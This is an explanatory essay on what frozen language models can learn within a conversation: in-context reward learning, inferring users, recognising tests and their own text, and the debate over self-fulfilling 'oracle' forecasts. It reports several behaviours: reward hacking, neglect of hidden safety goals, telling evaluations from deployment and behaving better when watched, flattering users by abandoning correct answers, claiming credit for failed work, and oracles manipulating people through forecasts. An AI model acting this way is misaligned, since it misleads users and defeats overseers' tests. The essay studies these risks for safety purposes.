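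Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tasks and models. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, the newest Claude models had a rate of 0% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model that developers trained with reinforcement learning to produce R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found frontier models earning high visible rewards while neglecting hidden safety goals, without any training on the task.

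Most of these results concern behaviour that a model brings to a task, so they don't show that it learned from rewards in its context. But they suggest that if a model already tends to pursue scores, it may only need the context to find out what the score is.

### Reward or imitation?

A model can improve over several attempts without learning anything from the rewards, because having its earlier attempts in the context may itself help. In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues tried to separate this effect from learning from rewards, using short programming problems and a text game about school science.

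In the main experiment, the model Qwen-3.5-9B attempted each programming problem 50 times, with some of its earlier attempts in the context. Depending on the run, these attempts appeared with their true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that presented the worst attempts as the best. All four versions did clearly better than retrying with no earlier attempts in the context, and their improvement curves were close together. If the rewards had caused the improvement, flipping them should have made the model worse.

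They then tested six models on a total of 360 model-problem pairs, using the same five earlier attempts in every condition. In 213 pairs, the history didn't help. In 133 it helped, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well as true ones. True rewards did best in only 14, which is probably a little low because ties counted against them.

Another experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated a program it had already seen. The researchers put ten attempts at a problem in the context and generated 500 new answers for each condition:

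| What the model saw | Repeated the worst attempt | Repeated the best attempt | Repeated any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.7% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Attempts all marked as zero | 2.3% | 1.7% | about 27% |
| True rewards and an instruction not to repeat failures | 2.4% | 2.3% | about 30% |
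| A written summary of the attempts | 0.5% | 1.9% | about 12% |

True rewards made the worst program less likely and the best one more likely, and flipping the rewards reversed this, but the effect was small. Seeing the worst program made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable on average, and on a logarithmic scale the largest effect of any reward was about 14% of that. The model generated the worst program more than three times as often after seeing it with its low score as when it had never seen it. Position mattered far more, since moving the best program to the end of the list raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

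The attempts didn't have to be correct. Shuffling their lines or inserting syntax errors left the average score almost unchanged, whereas replacing them with attempts at a different problem roughly halved it. The model seems to reuse relevant pieces of its earlier attempts.

*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) found an even stronger effect in eight very small models that played Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. After an illegal move, the program recorded the move and the reason it failed, then prompted the model again. On average, the record made each token of the failed move about four times as probable. Almost all of this increase came from seeing the move written down, and the message that it had failed made hardly any difference. Four of the eight models clearly showed the effect, and one showed the opposite. Telling the models not to repeat a failed move had no effect.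 Erasing the record didn't solve the problem either, because a model with no record tends to repeat its most probable mistake.

There is also evidence that models use the scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, built an attention layer that gives each earlier answer a weight equal to its score. In a simplified model, this layer reproduces a step of policy-gradient learning. They then showed real models eight scored answers and measured how much more probable each answer became. On reading and mathematics tasks, the correlation between an answer's score and its change in probability was between 0.49 and 0.74 in five models, and close to zero when they shuffled the scores.

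These correlations conflict with Kwon and colleagues' findings less than they might seem to. A correlation shows that better answers gained more probability than worse ones, but not that the gain was large. Kaneko and Baldwin also listed the answers from lowest to highest score, so the best ones came last, where Kwon and colleagues saw the most repetition. Shuffling the scores doesn't rule out an effect of position if the answers stayed in the same order.

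One reason rewards changed behaviour so much on the checklist task may be that a low score revealed a lot. The checklist had essentially two answers, complete or incomplete, so a score of −1 for one pointed to the other, whereas a low score for a program rules out only that program. Another reason may be that McKee-Reid and colleagues asked their models to reflect, which can help a model turn a score into a plan. In the last row of the table above, the model no longer tended to repeat its raw attempts when a written summary replaced them. Nobody has tested these two explanations against each other.

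Model size may also matter. Kwon and colleagues did not test any model known to have more than 100 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from the results of its own actions, which a model that mostly copied its history could hardly have done. But those results showed how each game worked, so they gave the model much more information than a reward alone would have.

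### Do the choices match an ideal learner's?

Even a model that responds to rewards may not respond predictably. One standard of good behaviour is posterior sampling, in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. An oracle that gives an 80% probability to the hypothesis that high forecasts cause runs would act on it in 80% of its attempts and explore the alternative in the rest. Theorists have shown that one type of transformer, trained to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards, would use posterior sampling under ideal conditions.

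Weiqin Chen and colleagues tested three such transformers on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. In the simpler versions, an ideal learner needs to know only how often it tried each option and the total reward from that option. The researchers sorted each of 5,000 histories from the smallest reward to the largest, which left those totals unchanged but systematically changed the transformers' choices. The transformers also violated the martingale condition in all but two of the tests, so their probabilities tended to move in directions that an ideal learner would already have taken into account.

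With 5,000 histories, a statistical test can detect very small deviations, and some of the transformers earned about as much as an ideal learner. The transformers were also small models trained for this purpose, and a chatbot might behave differently. Still, if the order of rewards matters, ten compliments followed by ten complaints could leave a model in a different state from the same twenty reactions mixed together, and a developer couldn't predict its next answer from the totals.

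### When the only feedback is approval or annoyance

Most people who talk to a chatbot respond by thanking it, complaining, or asking again in a sharper tone, rather than by scoring its answers. Researchers don't seem to have isolated the effect of such reactions on a frozen model, so what follows is an inference from the experiments above.

The closest experiment is in *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which gave rewards as short messages of praise or correction. The model first answered questions similar to the one it had to solve. The experiment treated the model's most common answer to each question as correct, and the model read the resulting message and commented on its reasoning. With this history in its context, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 7.9% to 18.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. The praise may have contributed little, since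 the history also contained worked solutions and the model's own comments. Performance also fell in later rounds as the context filled up.

A model probably learns little from a bare sign of annoyance when many other answers are possible. If the oracle writes a ten-page report on a bank and the supervisor replies with a sigh, the fault could be in the forecast, the length or the tone. The report also stays in the context, which may make the oracle more likely to write another like it. Praise may have more effect, because the answer a user has just praised is the latest one in the context, and the best attempt was most likely to be repeated when it came last.

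Annoyance is much more informative when the model can change its answer in only two directions. If the oracle announces a 40% risk and the supervisor says "another false alarm", the complaint points towards a lower number, just as the −1 pointed towards a completed checklist. In many of the exchanges that worry people, the model has a similar choice, such as whether to agree or disagree, encourage or discourage, or raise or lower an estimate. A frozen model could learn within a few turns of such an exchange to say what pleases the user, and the experiments with wrong test results suggest that it might give up a correct answer to do so.

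Training that rewarded approval would make this more likely, because a model that already tends to seek high ratings only has to learn from the conversation what this particular person approves of.

A developer could measure how much of this happens by swapping the user's approval and annoyance in a real transcript, much as Kwon and colleagues flipped the rewards. If the next forecast stays the same, the model is responding mainly to the evidence and its own earlier words. If the forecast moves towards whatever the user now seems to like, the model is learning from the user's mood.

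## Inferring who is asking and which words are the model's own

A model can also infer things about a user without improving at any task. If someone asks the bank oracle about their savings and mentions a pension, the oracle may infer that the customer is older and worried and still give the same forecast. Researchers detect such inferences by looking inside the model or by asking it directly.

### A picture of the user in the activations

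A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some fact from them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to look for a user model, meaning an internal representation of the person the network is talking to. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They fed these to LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, and added an unfinished sentence about the attribute, such as "I think the age of this user is". The probe then computed

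p = σ(w · x)

where x is the list of activations at the last token, w is a list of numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training changed only w. On conversations that the probes had not seen, the best ones were right 94% to 98% of the time.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. To test whether the chatbot used what the probe detected, the researchers pushed its activations towards one value of a user attribute and asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the setting that produced it, and succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights. With its activations set to a user of low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available.

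The user model also became more accurate as a conversation went on. In a study with 19 people, after six turns it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

The probes' high accuracy may be weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the text already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full text:

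share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A user who mentions grandchildren is probably not a teenager, and a probe could guess that from activations that merely carry the word "grandchildren". Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, against a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others. For example, if the text alone scores 0.95, the probe scores 0.96 and the maximum is 1, the probe has closed only a fifth of the remaining gap. The steering experiment is better evidence because the text stayed the same while the answers changed.

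In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined reading and steering, and used real chats. They showed a frozen model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the person wanted the truth or only confirmation. They treated the probabilities the model gave each option as its beliefs about the user, whether or not these were correct. They then trained two small maps until a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, gave the same answers about the user. One map compressed the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, and the other added those numbers to the second copy's activations.

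The 128 numbers encoded the model's beliefs about 13 user attributes, including income, emotional state and trust in AI. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing these numbers flipped 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% for editing the raw activations and 13% for a random change. But the edits also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes. Editing the model's inference about the user's intent changed how often it declined a request.

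Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on prompts that announced the user's attributes did poorly on natural chats. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural chats. Probes trained on natural chats scored about 0.7 on those inferences.

Larger models infer such things too. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method for translating the activations of Claude models into text, which can include traits of the user, such as gender. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models could identify people's politics from posts that were not explicitly political. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers pooled the predictions from many posts by the same person. A long conversation similarly gives a model many messages from one person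 to draw on.

Inferences about the user can affect answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 one of 280 user identities, then asked what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how confident it was that it would act that way. Its reported confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known people in AI than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. In a wider comparison, Askell's name lowered the reported confidence of 22 of 24 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiments, the models' visible reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials, so someone monitoring the reasoning would have missed nearly all of this. The name or e-mail address was in the context, but the models' information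 about the person came from training.

A model can also keep a mistaken picture of the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a small pilot in which models kept written notes on two simulated users for eight rounds. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 and another leading model built profiles with over 120 inferred attributes. GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept that note even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions told the models to retain earlier notes, which partly explains the profiles' growth, but the researchers never saw a model withdraw an inference because a later message contradicted it.

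Freezing the weights therefore doesn't stop an oracle from building up knowledge of its users within an episode.

### Telling a test from real use

A model can also infer what kind of situation it is in. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. It showed these to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

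Small differences between models mean little here. All the judges were more likely to judge a conversation to be real use if a Claude model had written the assistant's side, and which model wrote that side accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. A set of questions that worked well for one model could underestimate another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

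Probes avoid that last problem because they don't require asking the model anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. Garg's objection applies here too, since a prompt's wording alone may reveal that it is a test.

A model can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts in a fresh context. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the transcripts from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on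 real conversations mostly involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

They also measured metagaming, OpenAI's broad term for reasoning about how others train, test or monitor the model. It appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests and 0.12% of those from real use. For a more realistic test, they gave the model the beginnings of real conversations and had it write only the next reply. In this test, the rate on every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. However, a test of one reply may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns.

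A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test and changing behaviour can diverge substantially in open models. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which explicit reasoning about being in a test reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. Some of the good behaviour in those tests therefore depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

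Developers can't rule out that a model recognizes a test by checking whether it mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions this in tests and in deployment, but acknowledges that silence is no evidence that the model is unaware. Disguising tests better may not be enough either. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

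Freezing the weights therefore can't guarantee that an oracle will behave in use as it did in testing. If the developer tests the bank oracle on invented banks and the oracle can detect that they are invented, the results are weaker evidence about its answers to real depositors.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

As a conversation continues, more of the context consists of the model's own words. A model that learned by predicting other people's text can draw false conclusions from its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, where each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model learns from records of many such games, which leave out what the expert knew but show that the box the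 expert opens always contains the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it imitates the expert by picking at random and opens box 1. Let B be the box with the prize and A the box that the model opens. Before the choice, P(B = 1) is ½. If the model treats its own choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(B = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

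The 1 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in it, and the 0 is the probability that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 2. After picking box 1, the model becomes certain that it will find the prize there, but half the time it finds a frog. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

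The model's choice was random, so it contains no information about the prize. The do-operator, a notation from the study of causes, expresses the difference. P(B = 1 | A = 1) is the probability that the prize is in box 1 after we observe someone choosing that box in the usual way. P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) is the probability after an intervention, which sets the choice to box 1 regardless of where the prize is. The chance of choosing box 1, say q, is then the same in both cases:

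P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

A model that reasons this way stays at ½ until the box is open, because its own action is not evidence about the boxes. It then learns from the contents, so if it finds a frog in box 1, it knows that the prize is in box 2.

The delusion can also build up gradually. Suppose the expert names the right box 90% of the time, independently each time. If a model names box 1 at random and treats this as the expert's statement, the probability it assigns to box 1 rises from 50% to 90%. If it names box 1 again and makes the same mistake, the probability rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8%, although nobody has opened a box.

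Something similar could happen to the bank oracle. Its training text may include forecasts by analysts who had seen the banks' private accounts. If the oracle writes that a run is likely, it could treat that sentence as evidence that someone has seen bad accounts, and give a run a higher probability in its next forecast. This drift could happen without retraining or any reaction from depositors.

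The error can occur only if a hidden fact influenced the people in the training data. If the bank's accounts are in the context, the oracle's earlier forecast adds no information about them, and conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a sequence model either treatment, depending on the error signal. Some oracle designs train on questions about interventions. How far today's chatbots make this error is a separate, empirical question. Their later training differs from plain prediction and could teach them to treat their own words differently.

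### Do models recognise their own text?

A model must be able to tell which words are its own before it can treat them as interventions. The chat format's "assistant" label is not enough, since developers can write those messages by hand.

Models often do badly when researchers ask them directly who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on whether they had written a given text, and most rarely answered yes. When they had to say which of the ten had written it, their accuracy was close to chance. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to recognise their own outputs, while Davidson and colleagues found that models simply chose the answer they considered best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a direction in a small Llama model's activations that researchers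 could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

A model's predictions can differ between its own text and another model's even when its answers don't reflect the difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, and it did not appear in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had only the initial training on text.

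Part of the explanation is that a model assigns high probability to its own text, and predictable input makes its next predictions more confident. This could happen even if the model doesn't represent itself as the author. Low entropy also means confidence about the next word, not about the world, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model's own output makes it wrongly confident about facts.

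G. and Lindsey found a separate mechanism when they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When a prompt asks the model to think of a food, its activations contain information about the topic it intends before it writes the first word. They inserted an opening about haggis, and the model usually reported the insertion. They then replaced the activations stored for the prompt with those from a prompt that had asked about haggis. The inserted text now matched the stored intention, and the model stopped reporting it. Across five topics, the probability the model gave to an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

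More recent models can also do this, but unreliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences, such as liking independent video games more than blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own unaltered text in this experiment. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of one type of insertion.

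Some of the apparent recognition came from superficial cues. In one dataset, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful programming work than failed work, which looks more like taking credit than recognising authorship. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its successful work.

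### What needs a self-model

A model can infer a user's age, or recognise a test, from the transcript and its general knowledge, without having taken part in the conversation. Many of the transcripts that Li and colleagues used came from other models. Recognising its own style requires little more, since a reader can recognise a familiar novelist's style without being the novelist. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this ability a minimal self-model, but describes it as using statistical regularities to attribute authorship, without any memory of writing the text. Comparing a text with an intended topic is closer to self-knowledge, although a frozen network can recompute that intention from the user's question.

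The two-box problem requires more, because the model has to treat its choice as the product of its own guess, not of knowledge about the prize. That means understanding what caused its words. For an oracle, it matters most to understand the effects of its words, and it can understand the causes without the effects. The bank oracle could correctly ignore its earlier forecasts as evidence about the bank's accounts and still have no representation of the depositors who read them.

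## Anticipating its own influence from what it learned before the freeze

The bank oracle may not need to see how depositors react to its forecasts. Suppose the scaffold gives every question to a fresh copy of the oracle, and no question mentions an earlier forecast or what came of it. The oracle could still take its influence into account in four steps:

1. Before the freeze, it learns from its training text that AI systems make forecasts and that people act on them.
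2. It infers from the wording of a question that the question is addressed to such a system.
3. It predicts what depositors will do if the answer is 5%, and what they will do if it is 40%.
4. It lets that prediction affect which answer it gives.

None of these steps requires feedback after the freeze. Steps 1 to 3 require only general knowledge and ordinary inference. Step 4 depends on how the oracle's training generalised, which is the point researchers disagree about most.

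The knowledge in step 1 is easy to acquire because text from the web contains many discussions of forecasts that may have changed their own outcomes. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects such cases. For example, overconfident predictions that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US election may have lowered turnout, and a fatalistic forecast about Ebola may have helped to contain the disease early.

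In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes considers how to keep a predictor from learning that its inputs depend on its earlier outputs. A developer can stop it from learning this through experience by fixing the training data in advance or restoring the network's earlier state after each answer. Freezing the weights and wiping the context has much the same effect.

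It is harder to stop the predictor from working this out by reasoning. The developer could remove everything about advanced AI from the data, build a predictor with no representation of itself, or have an overseer delete the connection whenever it appears. Byrnes calls the data cleaning "utterly impossible" and has no worked-out method for the other two. A commenter on a related proposal had once helped anonymise customer data at an advertising company. The anonymised data met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow any record down to about three people.

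### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Much of the debate about step 4 goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an October 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. The story is about a forecasting system that is meant only to be accurate. Its answers shape events, because stocks rise or fall when it predicts they will. The characters also worry that it will nudge the world to be more predictable.

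Two days later, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, replied that a predictor would not seek self-fulfilling forecasts by default, because a learning algorithm does not automatically gain knowledge of itself. People have brains but must study them to learn how they work. Similarly, a predictor's picture of the world may include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, known for its accurate forecasts, without the predictor treating that machine as itself. Maxwell calls such a predictor a dualist.

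Maxwell compares it with a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing this, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overpriced. The analyst therefore looks for a column c such that

w(c) = c

where w(c) is what happens once column c has appeared. This search for a fixed point is an extra step on top of predicting. An ordinary predictor only processes its input data, which cannot include the answer it is still computing.

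Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that training favours simple networks, and that a dualist with detailed information about itself stores that information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of the Predict-O-Matic. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both, which would amount to recognising the Predict-O-Matic as itself. Maxwell answered that a network can merge two things only if it represents both as things. Someone who keeps seeing a stapler around the office may conclude that it is the same stapler each time, but a network doesn't observe its own machinery that way. They did not reach agreement.

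Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, raised a point that matters for frozen models. Finnveden expected a predictor to end up looking for fixed points if a developer keeps training it on the outcomes of its own forecasts. But if the developer trains it only on data that it could not affect, and then freezes it, Finnveden agreed that it probably won't. This is the strongest support for freezing in the debate, and it depends on the training data as well as on the freeze. (Finnveden may have overstated the danger of continued training, since gradient descent gives no direct credit for influence unless something else, such as a contest between models, adds it.)

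Maxwell had offered a prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. Bunthut's predictor has a crude model of the metal box on the user's desk, in which the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well the user protects them, which depends on the box's answer. If the box gives a low number, the user will neglect the records and rely on paper, which needs paperclips. The predictor therefore predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability.

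The predictor is the box, so it announces that number, and the number is correct. The predictor has only a false belief about a machine, not a desire for paperclips, and it makes that belief true by answering according to it.

### Trusting any reliable forecaster

Maxwell soon conceded that the problem was wider. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes a predictor that drafts a story about the future and revises it until the parts fit together. This predictor can reach a self-fulfilling forecast just by believing that some forecaster, not necessarily itself, is always right.

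Suppose the bank oracle predicts that a regulator will publish a forecast from another company's system, which has a perfect record. The oracle drafts a story in which the published forecast is 40%. Depositors react, and 42.6% of the banks in the story suffer runs. This error is inconsistent with the system's perfect record, so the oracle changes the forecast to 42.6%. That changes the depositors' reaction, and the oracle keeps revising the forecast until it reaches 99%. The oracle goes through the same steps as it would in retraining, but within a single answer, with no change to its weights and no self-model.

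Maxwell later doubted that this would always happen, because each revision fixes one mismatch and creates another, so the story may not become more plausible at every step. Still, a story with a self-fulfilling forecast has no mismatch left, so a thorough search will tend to end with one. A program could also find such a story without revising anything, by drafting a million stories and discarding those in which the reliable forecaster turns out to be wrong.

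Demski added that a predictor could anticipate a slow process and skip to its end. For example, someone might often ask a predictor what they will do next and tend to do whatever it says. Their behaviour becomes more regular, which makes the predictions more confident, which makes the behaviour more regular still. A predictor that anticipates this can predict the final pattern the first time they ask.

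Byrnes describes another way anticipated effects can influence an answer. In the example, someone asks a system to name a promising material for solar cells and then gives it journal articles about whichever material it names. The system is considering pyrite and hematite. If articles about pyrite tend to be strange, "pyrite" followed by such an article may seem less plausible than "hematite" followed by a sensible one. The system then answers "hematite" because of the article it expects to read next.

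A commenter objected that this is a mistake. If the answer "pyrite" always leads to an article about pyrite, the strangeness of such articles is no evidence against pyrite. A language model that picks one token at a time according to its probabilities should avoid the mistake, because the probability of "pyrite" doesn't depend on what comes later. Byrnes agreed but expected systems that judge whole scenarios by rules of thumb to make it. Many current models write out reasoning and compare possible answers before they reply, so they are more prone to the mistake than a model that answers immediately. Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes expected further training to correct the error. If so, freezing a model would preserve any error that remained.

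### An oracle that does not know it has outputs

Maxwell thought a predictor would lack a sense of itself by default. Byrnes had already proposed making this a design goal. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) describes a system that learns to fill in missing parts of internet data and gives itself no special place in its model of the world. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may have learned from news stories that an AI project uses that computer, but it won't infer that it is that project.

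Users can't question this system in the normal way, because it doesn't represent itself as having inputs or outputs. Instead, ordinary code searches its model of the world for, say, the most probable scenario in which someone cures cancer within ten years. If the scientists in that scenario combine two therapies, the users try combining them. Byrnes argued that such a system could not set out to manipulate anyone, because it doesn't represent its computations as affecting the world.

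The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that an oracle like this would probably be safe in that respect, but saw no way to build one. Knowing that it affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so training may well produce that knowledge. One of Byrnes's examples was an algorithm resembling the human neocortex, and humans are self-aware. Shah also saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be unaware of itself.

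Another commenter questioned whether a lack of self-awareness would make a system safe, since evolution has none but has produced organisms that preserve themselves and spread. Byrnes replied that DNA records what worked, whereas a system that cannot record "I did this, and that followed" would protect itself only by chance. This is a fair reply for a single frozen oracle, but a third commenter pointed out that people can keep the record instead. If they shut down some prediction projects and continue others, the oracles that survive will be those whose answers happened to protect their projects.

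Byrnes also raised a problem with the proposal. Once newspapers report the cancer cure, the system will read about a famous AI in Mexico. If users then search for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the least improbable scenario may be one in which scientists in Mexico consult their oracle and follow its advice. The system's answer is then a prediction of its own answer, based on what it has read about itself. If it predicts that the oracle in Mexico would be manipulative, it will produce manipulative advice.

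Byrnes considered this extremely unlikely, calling it a very specific error with no obvious cause. But Bunthut's paperclip example works exactly this way, and the web has many stories about manipulative AI that a system could take as descriptions of itself. Byrnes's precaution was to ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle. Freezing keeps later news out of this oracle's weights, but if a developer trains a successor on newer text, that text will include news about the earlier version.

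Other AI systems can cause the same problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats language models as predictors of the world and warns of potentially fatal problems when they predict the output of other AI systems, perhaps without anyone realising it. For example, if a user asks a model to continue a research report dated 2035, the model may judge that an AI probably wrote the report and imitate that AI.

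By 2021, Byrnes considered the term "self-awareness" a mistake. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* focuses instead on why each operation in a program happens. Byrnes calls an operation "4th-wall-breaking" if its expected effects outside the program make it more likely to happen. A network could learn to predict its own activations without ever choosing them for their effects. For the bank oracle, Byrnes was now trying to prevent step 4 instead of step 3.

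Byrnes was slightly optimistic about this, because a network that learns from already settled outcomes gains nothing by taking step 4. However, people who think they live in a simulation may try to influence whoever is running it, so this kind of behaviour can arise without a direct incentive. A commenter added that training might produce such a network because it is the simplest one that predicts well. Byrnes guessed that a network with no ability to plan in the real world would be simpler still, but was not very sure.

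### What historical data leave undecided

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) explains why the training data doesn't determine whether an oracle takes step 4. Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle trained on a historical record in which none of its predictions affected an outcome. Several rules fit such a record equally well, and they give different answers only once people start reading the predictions. The final weights implement one of these rules, but the developer can't tell which one from the training loss.

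For example, the bank oracle could have learned either of these rules:

- Announce how often runs would happen if nobody heard the forecast.
- Announce a number that will be correct after people have heard it.

For banks that failed or survived before the oracle existed, the two rules always give the same number. Once the oracle is in use, it announces 5% under the hidden-forecast rule, but under the other rule it could announce any of the three fixed points, including 99%.

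Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle counterfactual if it predicts a world in which its prediction has no influence, and factual if it predicts the real one. A counterfactual oracle isn't automatically safe. If someone asks you whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, your answer is about a fictional world, but you may still choose it to impress your friends. To be safe, an oracle must be "consequence-blind", meaning that it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing it. A factual oracle can in principle be consequence-blind too, if it doesn't connect its own prediction with the system it sees in the world, though it could still reach a fixed point by accident.

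Other forecasters complicate matters, as they did in Maxwell's argument. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people still read the other's, so the two can still arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast.

The record also doesn't show whether the oracle optimises for one episode or many. During training, the next question never depended on the last answer, so an oracle that tries to make each forecast as accurate as possible does exactly as well as one that optimises across every forecast it will ever make. In use, the oracle with the longer horizon could give a worse answer now to get easier questions later. What it would try to bring about depends on further details that the record doesn't settle, such as whether it maximises total accuracy, which would favour a rapid stream of easy questions, or minimises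 total error, which would favour getting people to stop asking.

An oracle that cares only about the current episode is called myopic. Hudson and Treutlein think that training may well produce myopic oracles by default, but they know of no way to guarantee or check this. Wiping the context between episodes doesn't guarantee myopia, because an oracle can care about later episodes even if it won't remember the current one, much as people write wills to influence events they won't live to see.

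Another open question is whether the oracle reports its honest estimate or the forecast with the best expected score. These are the same for outcomes it can't influence. But suppose there are two fixed points, one where an event has an 80% chance and another where it has a 30% chance. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at the first and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the second. An oracle that maximises its score will announce 80%, while an honest one has no reason to prefer either.

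Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honesty because it is simpler. Both kinds of oracle have to estimate the probabilities, but a score-maximiser also has to work out what to announce, and this extra work brought no benefit in training. Arguments from simplicity are hard to rely on, though. Hubinger used one to reach the much less comforting conclusion that a predictor would come to recognise itself.

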